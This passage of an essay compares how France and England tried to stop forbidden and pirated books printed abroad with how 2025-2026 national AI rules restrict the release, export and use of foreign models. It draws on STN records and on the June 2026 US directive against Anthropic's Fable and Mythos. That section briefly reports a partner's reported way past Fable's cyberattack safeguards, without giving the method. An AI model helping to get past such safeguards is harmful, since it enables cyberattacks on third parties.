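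The two methods agree on some of the leading titles. Excluding the STN's own editions from the database removes most of the oddities. *L'An 2440* then ranks near the top with 2,006 copies, and the du Barry biography ranks a little lower with 1,489. These were the first two books on Darnton's forbidden list. Burrows and Curran suspect that the biography's Lausanne publisher printed 5,000 copies or more, at least five times the normal run.

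The more important disagreement is about what share of the whole book trade forbidden books made up. Darnton had already conceded that he could not measure this share, and that one publisher's papers don't represent publishing in general.

### Estimates for the whole French market

Burrows therefore turned to other records. The most useful came from an amnesty that began in 1777, when inspectors went round the bookshops and stamped pirated editions to make them legal. The crown also introduced the *permission simple*, a licence to reprint a work without exclusive rights, and its registers list the authorised print runs. His estimates below cover the twenty years before the Revolution, except for the first row, which is a snapshot.

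| Type of book | Estimated copies | How Burrows reached the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pirated books in French shops at the time of the amnesty | 2 million | Scaled up from the 416,000 that inspectors stamped in forty towns |
| Pirated copies of the 660 titles open to a *permission simple* | perhaps 12 million | Drew on the stamping records and on samples of surviving editions, only a third of which had a licence |
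| Books with tacit permission | 3.7 million | Multiplied 3,663 recorded editions by 1,000 copies |
| "Libertine" books, meaning seriously forbidden ones | just under 3 million | Compared Darnton's list with the confiscated books found in the Bastille |

Burrows concludes that about half of all books sold in France were illegal in some way, but well over 75 per cent of those were pirated editions. Other historians estimate total production of French-language books across Europe at 50 to 60 million copies over the same period. On that estimate, libertine books would be only 5 or 6 per cent of the total.

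These figures are all uncertain. The stamping records survive for eight of the book trade's twenty districts. The multiplier of 1,000 is a convention, and since print runs usually fell between 500 and 2,000, the number of tacitly permitted books could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. The libertine estimate is probably the weakest, because the amnesty gave nobody a reason to show an inspector a banned book. Still, it would have to be several times too low for banned texts to have outnumbered pirated ones.

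Darnton's guess of half refers to books printed abroad, while Burrows's estimate of half refers to illegal books. A good deal of piracy took place inside France. Jean-Félix Charmet of Besançon had 5,275 pirated copies of a Catholic prayer manual, *L'Ange conducteur*, in his shop when it was inspected in 1778, all of which he had printed himself. If such domestic piracies made up much of the illegal half, then illegal imports were well short of half the market, and Darnton's guess looks high unless legal imports were also substantial.

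The devotional manual *L'Ange conducteur* was also the most common pirated book in the stamping records. Besançon's booksellers held 18,730 copies, in a town of 32,000 people. Next came other devotional works, which a reviewer in History Today calls the real unknown best-sellers of the age. Historians had overlooked them partly because owners wore them out. In a combined catalogue of the world's libraries, Burrows found 165 entries for editions of *Candide* from 1759 to 1789, and eleven for *L'Ange conducteur*. Surviving copies are therefore a poor guide to what sold, and they make the banned classics that collectors kept seem more popular than they were.

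### What the figures show about banned books

Three million copies over twenty years is 150,000 a year, so if the crown aimed to keep forbidden books from every reader, it failed. But forbidden books were a small share of what people bought, and most of the foreign and pirated print in French shops posed no threat to Church or king.

The proportion could be much higher in a particular shop. Over almost twenty years, the STN sent 7,064 books to Charles-Antoine Charmet, Jean-Félix's elder brother, and later to his widow. Of these, 1,661 (nearly a quarter) were libertine, though fewer than a tenth of those were sexual slanders about public figures. Charmet was one of the two largest booksellers in Besançon, and historians have regarded him as a specialist in clandestine books, so his share shouldn't be applied to the whole country.

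Pamphlets slandering Marie-Antoinette probably didn't circulate in any number before the Revolution, despite their later fame. The STN bought its first in May 1790, a work published in London in February 1789. The French customs registers first record a seizure of such a pamphlet on 7 July 1789, a week before the fall of the Bastille. Either source alone might have missed a secret trade, but smugglers who kept their goods out of the STN's accounts could not have ensured that customs never caught a crate.

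The evidence is also uneven over time. It is best from about 1771 until 1783, when a French order sharply reduced the Swiss trade. After that, the STN was mostly selling off old stock. Curran reports that Voltaire's sales through the firm fell from 13,601 copies in the 1770s to 1,954 in the 1780s, and d'Holbach's from 2,645 to 203. The figures alone don't show whether this was due to a change in taste, in policing or in the STN's business.

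No definitive list of banned books exists, so FBTEE offers several, including Darnton's and the inventory of the Bastille. Protestant Bibles mostly don't appear on these lists, although they were technically illegal in France and the STN sold many of them.

Nearly all the records trace books only as far as the bookseller, so they can't show who bought a copy, whether the buyer lent it to others, or what anyone thought of it.

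### England

The figures for England are far sparser, because the STN sold too little there for its accounts to support any conclusion. Some of the books that did arrive came through Gosse, who forwarded them to a dealer in London. They were mainly French books and arrived long after licensing had ended, so they aren't a test of the English system.

For the period when England licensed books, historians have only scattered estimates of the output of individual presses, such as Tyndale's printer in Worms and the separatists' press in Leiden. They do not know how many copies reached England and escaped burning by the bishops. They also lack a good total for all new English books, because publishers entered only a minority of them in the Stationers' register. Historians can show that forbidden books reached English readers, but not what share of the market they had.

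## What did governments do about foreign presses, and what worked?

### Pressure on the host state

In July 1771 *Le Gazetier cuirassé* ("The Armour-Plated Gazetteer") appeared in London, full of scurrilous stories about Louis XV, his ministers, the clergy and the nobility. Its author, Charles Théveneau de Morande, was a Frenchman living there. He accused the ministry of despotism while Chancellor Maupeou was forcing a reform on the French high courts and exiling judges who resisted. French officials could not act against a London printer themselves, so they asked other governments to do so.

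Seaward follows the campaign through diplomatic correspondence. In January 1772, after rumours of a new edition in Geneva, the French envoy there, Hennin, found that the bookseller Jacques-Benjamin Téron was selling the book. The city's governing council jailed Téron briefly. Papers in his shop showed that he had received 100 copies from Marc-Michel Rey in Amsterdam, so the French ambassador at The Hague persuaded Dutch officials to search Rey's premises. They found more copies, and the States-General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, decided to punish Rey. He went before the local magistrates, but it isn't clear whether they imposed any penalty.

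Geneva's council had given way grudgingly. It claimed that Téron had never asked for the books and had sent none to France. Its secretary blamed the police, who had read the book and forgotten they were supposed to stop its sale. Hennin thought the council had known about the sales all along.

The British gave France little help. England had not required a licence to print since 1695, and libel law was of little use to people who lived abroad. The two countries were also enemies, so British ministers had no reason to protect the French king's reputation. The comte de Vergennes, foreign minister from 1774, lobbied the British government unsuccessfully from 1782 to 1784 for a law against such books.

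Even a small neighbour could refuse if enough money was at stake. In August 1771 d'Aiguillon, the French foreign minister, wanted Geneva to stop a reprint of the *Encyclopédie*. Hennin warned him that more than twenty presses were working on it every day. One of the Cramer brothers sat on the council, and several other councillors had a stake in the book trade, directly or through relatives. D'Aiguillon dropped the matter. The work was already twenty years old, and a foreign edition was more of a threat to French publishers' profits than to the crown.

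Officials abroad seldom openly refused to help. They asked for proof, insisted on authorisation from their own government before a search, or said they knew nothing, and evidence could disappear during the delay. A French diplomat in The Hague suspected that Dutch officials were warning booksellers about the titles France was looking for.

Host states did have censorship of their own, but they designed it around local concerns:

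- Neuchâtel required printers to submit manuscripts to censors of the state and the town. One man had to read for the whole principality, and printers could simply not show him anything risky. The STN's director Ostervald was a close friend of one censor, and another had the firm print his own book on Swiss politics.
- Geneva made printers and booksellers get official approval to trade, but did not examine books before publication.
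- The Dutch also had no censorship before publication. They condemned books afterwards, and since rules differed from town to town, a printer could often escape punishment by moving.

These governments could act quickly when a book offended them. In February 1785 the Brussels authorities arrested the abbé Duvernet, a French writer, for slandering local officials. They also found copies of a libel on Marie-Antoinette at his lodgings. A French diplomat had reported that libel to Vergennes in 1783, when Brussels already had Duvernet under surveillance, and Vergennes chose to take no further action.

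France had more success when it could appeal to the superiors of local officials. In 1780 it wanted to stop a pamphlet, printed in Liège, that supported rights for Jews. After a French diplomat involved the prince-bishop who ruled the territory, the mayor confiscated more than a hundred copies.

Vergennes tried the same approach in October 1782, when printers in Neuchâtel were selling works by the comte de Mirabeau. One was *Des Lettres de cachet et des prisons d'état*, an attack on imprisonment by royal order that Mirabeau had written in prison. Because Neuchâtel belonged to the king of Prussia, Vergennes enlisted the Prussian ambassador to France, who went to the town. The authorities jailed the three partners of the firm Fauche fils aîné, Favre et Witel for three days and closed their shop for two months. This was prompt cooperation by the standards of the time, but about 13,000 copies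 reached the European market, and the partners went on printing Mirabeau's works after their release. According to an associate of the firm, Mirabeau had shown the manuscript to several prominent local officials that summer.

### The Pilgrim Press

England got a more complete result in Leiden in 1619, against a much smaller press with few influential friends. James I's ambassador, Sir Dudley Carleton, identified the separatist William Brewster as the printer of *Perth Assembly* and demanded his arrest. The Dutch had good reason to oblige, because their truce with Spain was due to expire in 1621 and they wanted English support. James had also backed the side that had just won a bitter dispute in the Dutch church.

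Carleton complained in his letters that the bailiff, a drunkard, took the wrong man. The bailiff had caught Thomas Brewer, who paid for the press, while Brewster went into hiding. Brewer was a member of Leiden University, which claimed jurisdiction over him and insisted on guarantees for his safe return before he went to England for questioning. The authorities seized the type, and the press never reopened. Brewster sailed on the *Mayflower* the next year.

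Carleton had closed one press for good, but its best-known author, David Calderwood, went elsewhere and kept publishing with little interruption. Calderwood, who had written *Perth Assembly*, had more tracts in print in 1620, and a longer attack on the bishops, *The Altar of Damascus*, followed in 1621.

### Buying the edition

After diplomacy failed in London, the French government tried bribery and kidnapping. Morande was by then preparing a scandalous biography of Madame du Barry, the king's mistress. Some French agents negotiated with him while others planned to abduct him, but a Frenchwoman called Madame de Godeville discovered the plot and helped him escape.

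In March 1774 the playwright Beaumarchais went to London and signed an agreement with Morande on the French government's behalf. Morande burned the entire edition and promised never to attack the government in print again. In return the government cleared his debts and gave him an annuity of 4,000 livres. He later became a French spy.

The agreement suppressed the book, but another writer, Pidansat de Mairobert, produced his own life of du Barry. It was the best-selling biography that the STN was buying in 1776.

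Other writers heard about the payment and tried to get one too. In March 1783 Vergennes sent a police inspector, Receveur, to London to stop the publication of two *libelles*. One accused Marie-Antoinette of infidelity, and the other described the love affairs of the princess of Bouillon. The author, Pelleport, and the publisher, Boissière, rejected the sums Receveur offered. Pelleport then threatened to publish two more, one about the queen and one about Vergennes himself. Burrows concludes that nobody wrote either one. The book about the princess came out that year despite Receveur's mission. A government that paid for silence could not be sure that the book existed, or that the author would destroy every copy.

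After this failure Vergennes stopped paying. From 1786 the comtesse de La Motte and her husband threatened to publish their account of the diamond necklace affair, a fraud in which they had used the queen's name to obtain a very expensive necklace. The ministry ignored them. The comtesse's memoirs did come out, but not until February 1789, more than two years after the threats began.

### Bishop Tunstall and the Testaments

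The best-known purchase of forbidden books may not have happened as people tell it. According to Edward Hall's chronicle, printed in 1548, Cuthbert Tunstall, the bishop of London, was in Antwerp in 1529 and wanted to buy up Tyndale's New Testaments and burn them. He asked a merchant, Augustine Packington, to find them, unaware that Packington was Tyndale's friend. Tyndale was delighted to sell, because the money would pay his debts and finance a corrected edition. Soon more Testaments than before were reaching England. Hall adds that a captured reformer later told Thomas More that the bishop had been the exiles' best source of support.

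There are reasons to doubt this. Hall sympathised with the reformers, and he reports private conversations word for word about twenty years after the event. Tyndale's revised Testament did not appear until 1534, which is a long delay if the bishop had just paid for it. Many of the copies on sale in Antwerp were also pirated, so they weren't Tyndale's to sell.

English bishops did buy Testaments, though. Letters from 1527 show that William Warham, the archbishop of Canterbury, had spent about £66 on copies from abroad and asked other bishops to share the cost. The bishop of Norwich sent him ten marks, or nearly £7. Whatever Tyndale received, buying up copies was unlikely to work for long because several Antwerp printers could produce more. Beaumarchais had an easier task, since Morande still had his edition and nobody else had the text.

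### Making an example of someone

The French ministry could not punish every foreign publisher, so it punished one to frighten the others. D'Aiguillon hoped Téron's imprisonment would restrain other greedy booksellers. Penalties abroad were usually light, at most a few days or weeks in prison, though France could be much harsher with its own subjects.

The widow Stockdorf, a bookseller in Strasbourg, was jailed in the Bastille in 1771 for bringing *Le Gazetier cuirassé* and d'Holbach's *Système de la nature* to Paris. In March 1773 officials raided her shop, found more forbidden books, including libels on Louis XV and du Barry, and held her in the Bastille for over four months. In July they tied her up in a public square in Paris with a sign describing her as a repeat offender, and banned her from Paris and Strasbourg for nine years. A letter in her shop named a supplier in Maastricht, Du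 Four, and the Dutch authorities seized his papers and books at France's request. She also bought from publishers in Geneva, Lausanne and the German states, but d'Aiguillon, the French foreign minister, took no action against them.

Seaward finds signs in the STN's accounts that such examples worked. Samuel Fauche had lost his place in the firm over the pamphlet *Le Gazetier cuirassé*. The STN also handled 374 copies of Mirabeau's erotic novel *Le Libertin de qualité* but sent none to France, and it sent only 23 copies of his book on royal imprisonment there. French readers wanted these books, and the printer was in the same town as the STN.

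But the STN was unusually easy to frighten, because about a third of its sales were in France and Ostervald cared about his good name. Seaward accepts that the threat worked better on large, respectable houses than on marginal dealers who specialised in forbidden books. The accounts also record only where the STN sent the books, so a copy sold to another Swiss dealer could still have ended up in France. The STN's caution probably moved the trade in Mirabeau's books to bolder firms more than it reduced that trade.

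### The order of 12 June 1783

The crown had earlier tried to restrict imports generally with a duty in 1771, but the duty failed because French booksellers couldn't do without foreign supplies. Provincial dealers protested, and the government reduced the duty twice before abolishing it in April 1775. After Receveur's failure in London, Vergennes tried a different method.

On 12 June 1783 he ordered the *ferme générale*, the body that collected customs and other taxes, to send every imported book, whether banned, pirated or legal, to Paris for inspection before it went on to its destination. Friendly guild officials in Lyon and Rouen could no longer clear the crates. The inspectors were now officers of the Paris booksellers' guild, which had good reason to be strict with goods meant for its provincial competitors.

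Provincial booksellers had to pay to send imported books to Paris and back. A bookseller in Lille might now have to send a crate from the Austrian Netherlands, a few miles away, to Paris and wait for its return. Complaints from Lille reached the government by 25 June. In July Périsse-Duluc, an official of the Lyon guild, called the order a total ban on foreign books. French exports suffered too, because booksellers often paid foreign houses in books instead of money.

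*The geography and control of the clandestine book trade in France, 1770-89* (2021) describes bulk smuggling past the customs posts as costly, difficult and tried only by desperate dealers. Porters could carry small loads over the mountains, but wholesale shipments generally had to use the official routes, which the order now directed to Paris.

The STN's trade with the French provinces fell sharply. By January 1784 it was sending almost nothing to Geneva, through which it had also supplied French readers. In 1785 and 1786 together, it sent only about 2,500 books to western France and hardly any to the other provinces. French clients took an average of very roughly 6,500 copies a year over the firm's whole life, so this was a drop of about four fifths, not counting Paris.

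Vergennes was only partly responsible for that. The STN had too many customers who didn't pay, and by August 1785 it had a deficit of 75,000 livres. But other foreign publishers declined around the same time, including Samuel Fauche's own business in Neuchâtel and the presses in Lausanne. The Société typographique de Bouillon, in a small duchy on France's northern border, published only about twenty books between 1784 and 1793. These publishers probably didn't all have the same bad debts. Brown blames the STN's collapse on tighter regulation and then the Revolution in *Any Book You Like*.

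Burrows goes further and argues that measures of 1777 and 1783 together closed France's borders to pirated and seriously forbidden books. The evidence is stronger for 1783 than for 1777. The 1777 reforms, which included the amnesty for pirated editions, may have made piracy less profitable, but they can't have closed the border to the STN, because its sales were highest in 1781 and 1782.

Booksellers soon found ways around the order. Some asked for permission to receive their crates directly, and officials often agreed. Others had crates sent directly without asking. Périsse-Duluc listed eleven methods of smuggling that would still work, though he wanted the order to look useless so that it would be withdrawn. Enforcement was inconsistent. In June 1784 a bookseller in Liège complained that customs had sent his books for Turin to Paris, although several earlier crates had crossed France without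 trouble.

The economic damage was probably a bigger problem for the government than evasion. Officials considered employing their own wagon drivers, who would be harder to bribe, but decided that most booksellers could not afford it. In November 1785 the government exempted books that were only passing through France. By June 1786 crates for French buyers were no longer routinely going to Paris, and the STN's accounts suggest that the border was fairly open again by the end of the year. Vergennes died in February 1787. By May officials would no longer accept the harm the order was doing to provincial booksellers. The order had severely restricted imports for about three years.

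### Tacit permissions and Malesherbes

France could also compete with foreign presses by allowing more books to be printed at home. Tacit permissions already existed when Malesherbes took over the royal book office in 1750, but he used them much more. He explained why in memoranda from 1758 and 1759, later published as *Mémoires sur la librairie*.

Malesherbes thought the law demanded more than officials could enforce. A formal privilege carried the king's authority, and the censor's approval appeared in the book. Many books were too bold for such an endorsement but too widely wanted for a ban to succeed. If the office refused them, a printer in Holland or Switzerland would produce them, French readers would buy them anyway, and French printers and papermakers would lose the work. Malesherbes later wrote that someone who had read only formally approved books would be almost a century behind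 the times.

A tacit permission also protected the censor, because his name was not printed in the book. In 1758 Jean-Pierre Tercier, a senior foreign ministry official who also worked as a censor, approved *De l'esprit*, in which the philosopher Helvétius traced human conduct to self-interest. The book appeared with a royal privilege rather than a tacit permission and caused a scandal, and Tercier lost his post at the ministry. Even in their own records, officials pretended that books with tacit permissions were foreign editions seeking approval for sale in France.

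Authors still ran a risk, because the book office could choose not to enforce the rules but did not control the judges. Rousseau's *Émile* was printed in Paris in 1762 with Malesherbes's knowledge, under a false imprint from The Hague. Within weeks, the Paris high court condemned the book and ordered Rousseau's arrest, and he fled to Switzerland.

The policy must have kept some printing in France. Nobody can say how much, because some of the books with tacit permission really were foreign editions and others might never have been published without the policy. It was no use for the books that most worried the government. No minister would have allowed a Paris printer to publish *Le Gazetier cuirassé*, for example, even under a false address.

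### Did concentrating on a few books work?

Seaward argues that French censorship abroad could be remarkably successful because ministers concentrated on a few libels. After 1783 Vergennes ignored even some of those. In 1786 the French ambassador at The Hague wanted action against the writer Chesneau de La Tour, whom the Dutch had arrested with copies of a pamphlet that worried the French. Vergennes checked that no copies had reached Paris and left him to the Dutch.

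Seaward's count of official actions against foreign books and pamphlets peaks in 1782 and declines from 1784. The decline does not by itself show that fewer books were coming in, because the count would also fall if ministers chose to ignore more of them. Better evidence is that no major new libel appeared abroad between 1783 and La Motte's memoirs in 1789, and that customs officers seized no pamphlets against the queen until July 1789. Threats to publish continued in those years, but very few led to books that people could buy.

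The two best-known campaigns before 1783 were less clearly successful. *Le Gazetier cuirassé* seems to have circulated widely despite action in three countries, and thousands of copies of Mirabeau's book were on sale. Punishment did not deter some offenders. The Imbert brothers, who wrote libels, were imprisoned in the Bastille in 1772 and again in 1782. After their release, one joined Duvernet in Brussels to write more, and the other published *La Chronique scandaleuse* in 1783.

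Lenoir, the head of the Paris police, later judged that the government had failed to stop books about Louis XV's private life, but thought the decision to ignore libels after 1783 had worked. He had helped make that decision, so he was not a neutral judge of it.

Seaward's claim therefore holds best for 1783 to 1786, when Vergennes combined the inspection order with a refusal to pay. It's hard to say which mattered more for libels. The order made all imports expensive, while the refusal removed a reason to threaten to publish a libel. From 1787 a financial and political crisis led printers in France to produce hundreds of pamphlets, and foreign presses couldn't keep up with the news. The ministry then had less need to police foreign presses and much less time to do it.

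### What reduced supply, and for how long

| Measure | What became scarcer | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the Pilgrim Press, 1619 | Books from that press | Permanently, though Calderwood was in print elsewhere by 1620 |
| Buying Morande's edition, 1774 | One life of du Barry | Permanently, though a rival life was on sale by 1776 |
| Import duty, 1771 | Foreign books of every kind | A few months at the full rate; abolished in 1775 |
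| Inspection in Paris, 1783 | Foreign books of every kind in the provinces | About three years |
| Refusing to pay blackmailers, 1783 | Probably new libels on the court | Until 1789 |

Only the duty and the inspection order reduced the supply of foreign books in general, and both did so by making bulk imports expensive. They affected harmless reprints as well as Enlightenment treatises, so French booksellers fought them and the government gave them up.

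Suppressing a single title took fewer resources, but the government usually had to act before the edition was on sale. Once several printers had the text, as with Tyndale's Testament, burning or buying copies did little to keep it out. Tacit permissions lasted longer than any of the import controls because French printers profited from them, but they covered only books the state was willing to let people read.

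## Which national AI rules could a foreign model get round?

AI rules restrict a model's release, export, or import and use. A foreign model gets round a rule only if it gives people what the rule denies them and the rule binds neither the model's developer nor its users. Many AI rules don't require a developer to get a licence or other permission before releasing a model.

| Rule | What it restricts | Must someone get permission first? | Does it bind a developer abroad? |
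|---|---|---|---|
| US federal review of new models | Release | No, the review is voluntary | Only one that takes part |
| US state laws on the most advanced models | Release | No | Only if the state can enforce them there |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Release | No | Yes in law, less surely in practice |
| Chinese rules on public AI services | Release | Yes | Yes, if it serves the Chinese public |
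| US control on closed weights, 2025 (rescinded) | Export | Yes | Not if it published the weights |
| US directive to Anthropic, June 2026 (lifted) | Export | Yes | No |
| US rule on overseas computing, November 2026 | Export | Yes | Indirectly, through data centres |
| Bans on government devices | Use | No, they are outright bans | No, they bind the user |

### Rules on release

The United States does not require a federal licence for new models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order for voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. MacCarthy (2026) points out in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models, whether foreign or American. He calls the review voluntary in name only,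 because a company that refuses risks export controls or some other intervention.

Officials can still test a foreign open-weight model after its release. The US standards agency NIST did a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. But no federal rule requires a model to pass such a test before it is sold.

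Several states have gone further than the federal government, though not as far as licensing. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. New York's law follows in 2027, and Illinois legislators passed a bill in May 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (2026). A foreign developer that ignored California's law would avoid some paperwork, but the law does not stop an American rival from releasing the same model.

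The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on the European market, wherever the developer is based. The developer must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The developer does not need approval before releasing the model.

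Developers who publish their weights under a genuinely free licence are exempt from the first two of these duties. If they are outside the EU, they also don't have to appoint a representative there, so the authorities may have nobody local to deal with.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a figure of about 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, well over the threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce serious risks, test the model against attacks and report incidents, even if the weights are public. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them and order them to withdraw a model. Enforcement still depends on European jurisdiction over the developer, as CEPS observed. A withdrawal also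 would not stop people using copies they had already downloaded.

The Act also has rules for European businesses that use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, which the EU has postponed to late 2027. These rules apply to the business using the model, so it cannot avoid them by choosing a foreign one.

China's licensing system is the closest modern equivalent of the French royal book office. Anyone, foreign or Chinese, who wants to offer a model to the Chinese public must first submit it to the Cyberspace Administration and show that it complies with strict content controls. By Graylin and Rosenwasser's count, more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, and products must display their filing numbers. The rule covers only public services, so it does not apply to a Chinese company that downloads foreign weights and runs them only for its own staff. *Knives Are Out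 for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) mentions reports that Beijing is also considering export controls on open-weight models.

### Rules on export

Unlike the French and English laws, which restricted readers at home, an export control restricts users abroad. A user in Brazil, for example, can therefore get round an American export licence requirement by running a foreign model in place of the American one, even if the foreign model never enters the United States.

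The Biden administration issued the first American export control on weights in January 2025. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, but excluded any model whose weights were public. A licence can't control who receives a file that anyone can download, but the exclusion also meant that a foreign developer could give a model away to customers to whom an American company couldn't send closed weights without a licence. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and said it had "stifled American innovation".

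### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially for cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Three days later Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes its main demand, that Anthropic obtain an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or giving it to any foreign person, wherever that person was. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

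The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone that evening, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

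This was licensing, although it applied to only two models from one company and began after their release. A foreign developer with an equally capable model did not need the US government's permission.

### Was access an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that an export now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, so it is hard to reconcile with an order covering every foreigner. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

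The main dispute was over whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Giving a foreigner the weights probably counts as a release. But someone using Fable sends a request and gets an answer without seeing the weights. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it stated that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release.

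Commerce's likely reply was that users could copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. The essay casts doubt on this because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the government had a plausible legal framework, because some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. But he doubts that this justified a ban on all foreign use unless Anthropic's safeguards really were inadequate. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which he takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

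The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known.

### How the directive ended

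On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day.

Anthropic's concessions included a new filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The company also promised the government early access to its most capable new models, along with staff to help test them. CyberScoop reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but saw "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in the administration's AI policy.

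A legal challenge began on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, leaving open whether access to a model can count as an export.

### What people said about Chinese models

While the ban was in force, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do. Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model, found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same attack demonstration. So did several American models. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if it is right, the directive denied foreigners help they could already get elsewhere.

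That doesn't mean they could get the equivalent of Mythos. Anthropic maintained that the method had not exposed any abilities unique to Mythos. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, which opposed the ban, pointed to the latest Chinese releases but conceded that they did not prove parity. It also accepted that an export control could provide "friction and time". The ban therefore had little value if the government was worried about the particular flaw in Fable, though a delay may have been useful if its concern was the underlying model.

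The day after the directive, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it promoted as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model built on one from China's Alibaba, and Japan's Sakana advertised advanced capability "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser present all three as responses to the ban. The advertising and timing may have been, but Z.ai can't have trained a model in a day, so GLM-5.2 would have existed anyway.

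The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* gave more weight to the longer-term risk that governments that had seen the United States withdraw a model without warning would prefer to depend on Chinese suppliers.

### A licence for computing power

Since 19 November 2026 the United States has also required licences for some of the computing power that foreign developers need to make their models. The new Commerce Department rule covers certain overseas data centres that remotely provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some existing providers must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

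The rule could delay the next Chinese model, but it does not restrict anyone's use of one. An anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* said that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The source expected Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027. These are early guesses, and an analyst told VOA that other Chinese developers depend less on overseas data centres.

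France had done the opposite with paper, taxing it at home but not when it left for the Swiss presses.

### Rules aimed at foreign models

Few governments have tried an AI restriction as broad as England's import ban of 1662. In early 2025 Australia, Taiwan and several American states, including Texas and New York, banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek from government devices or agencies. These rules bind officials, who must comply wherever the developer is based.

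In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The order concerned personal data that DeepSeek collected through its own service. It did not affect Italians who downloaded the weights and ran the model at home, because they sent DeepSeek no data.

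Two proposals in Congress would restrict the American government's use of Chinese models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes both:

- The *China FIREWALL Act*, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October 2026, would ban federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern". It would also cover software built on those models, so an American company could lose federal sales because of the model inside its product.
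- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would ban the Defense Department from using models from a list of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It would extend to models substantially derived from theirs, which is meant to stop suppliers from relabelling a Chinese model or changing it slightly.

Neither proposal had become law by mid-October, and neither would stop a private company with no government customers from using a Chinese model.

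The US executive branch has threatened more action against Chinese AI developers than it has taken. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List in June 2026, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, after the launch of Kimi K3, officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation. By mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

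The Entity List requires suppliers to get a licence before sending American goods or technology to a listed company. Listing a developer could therefore deprive it of chips and software, but would not in itself stop Americans from downloading a model it had already published.

Officials also considered using emergency economic powers to restrict commercial dealings involving Chinese models. Those powers have an exception for "informational materials" to protect the free exchange of information, and lawyers have argued that it covers an AI model. In response to the threatened restrictions, 179 AI companies signed a letter asking the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later signed too.

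MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but would ban any model, American or foreign, that failed a safety test. He would enforce the ban through the companies that distribute and run models. Most people download weights from a site such as Hugging Face or use a model on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law applies to all of these companies. The AI reporter Tony Peng objects that such a ban would stop only legitimate American users, since attackers abroad would still download the file. MacCarthy accepts that offshore servers leave a gap and wants an agreement with China to close it. Even without an agreement, his ban could keep a dangerous model out of ordinary American businesses, though an attacker might still get a copy.

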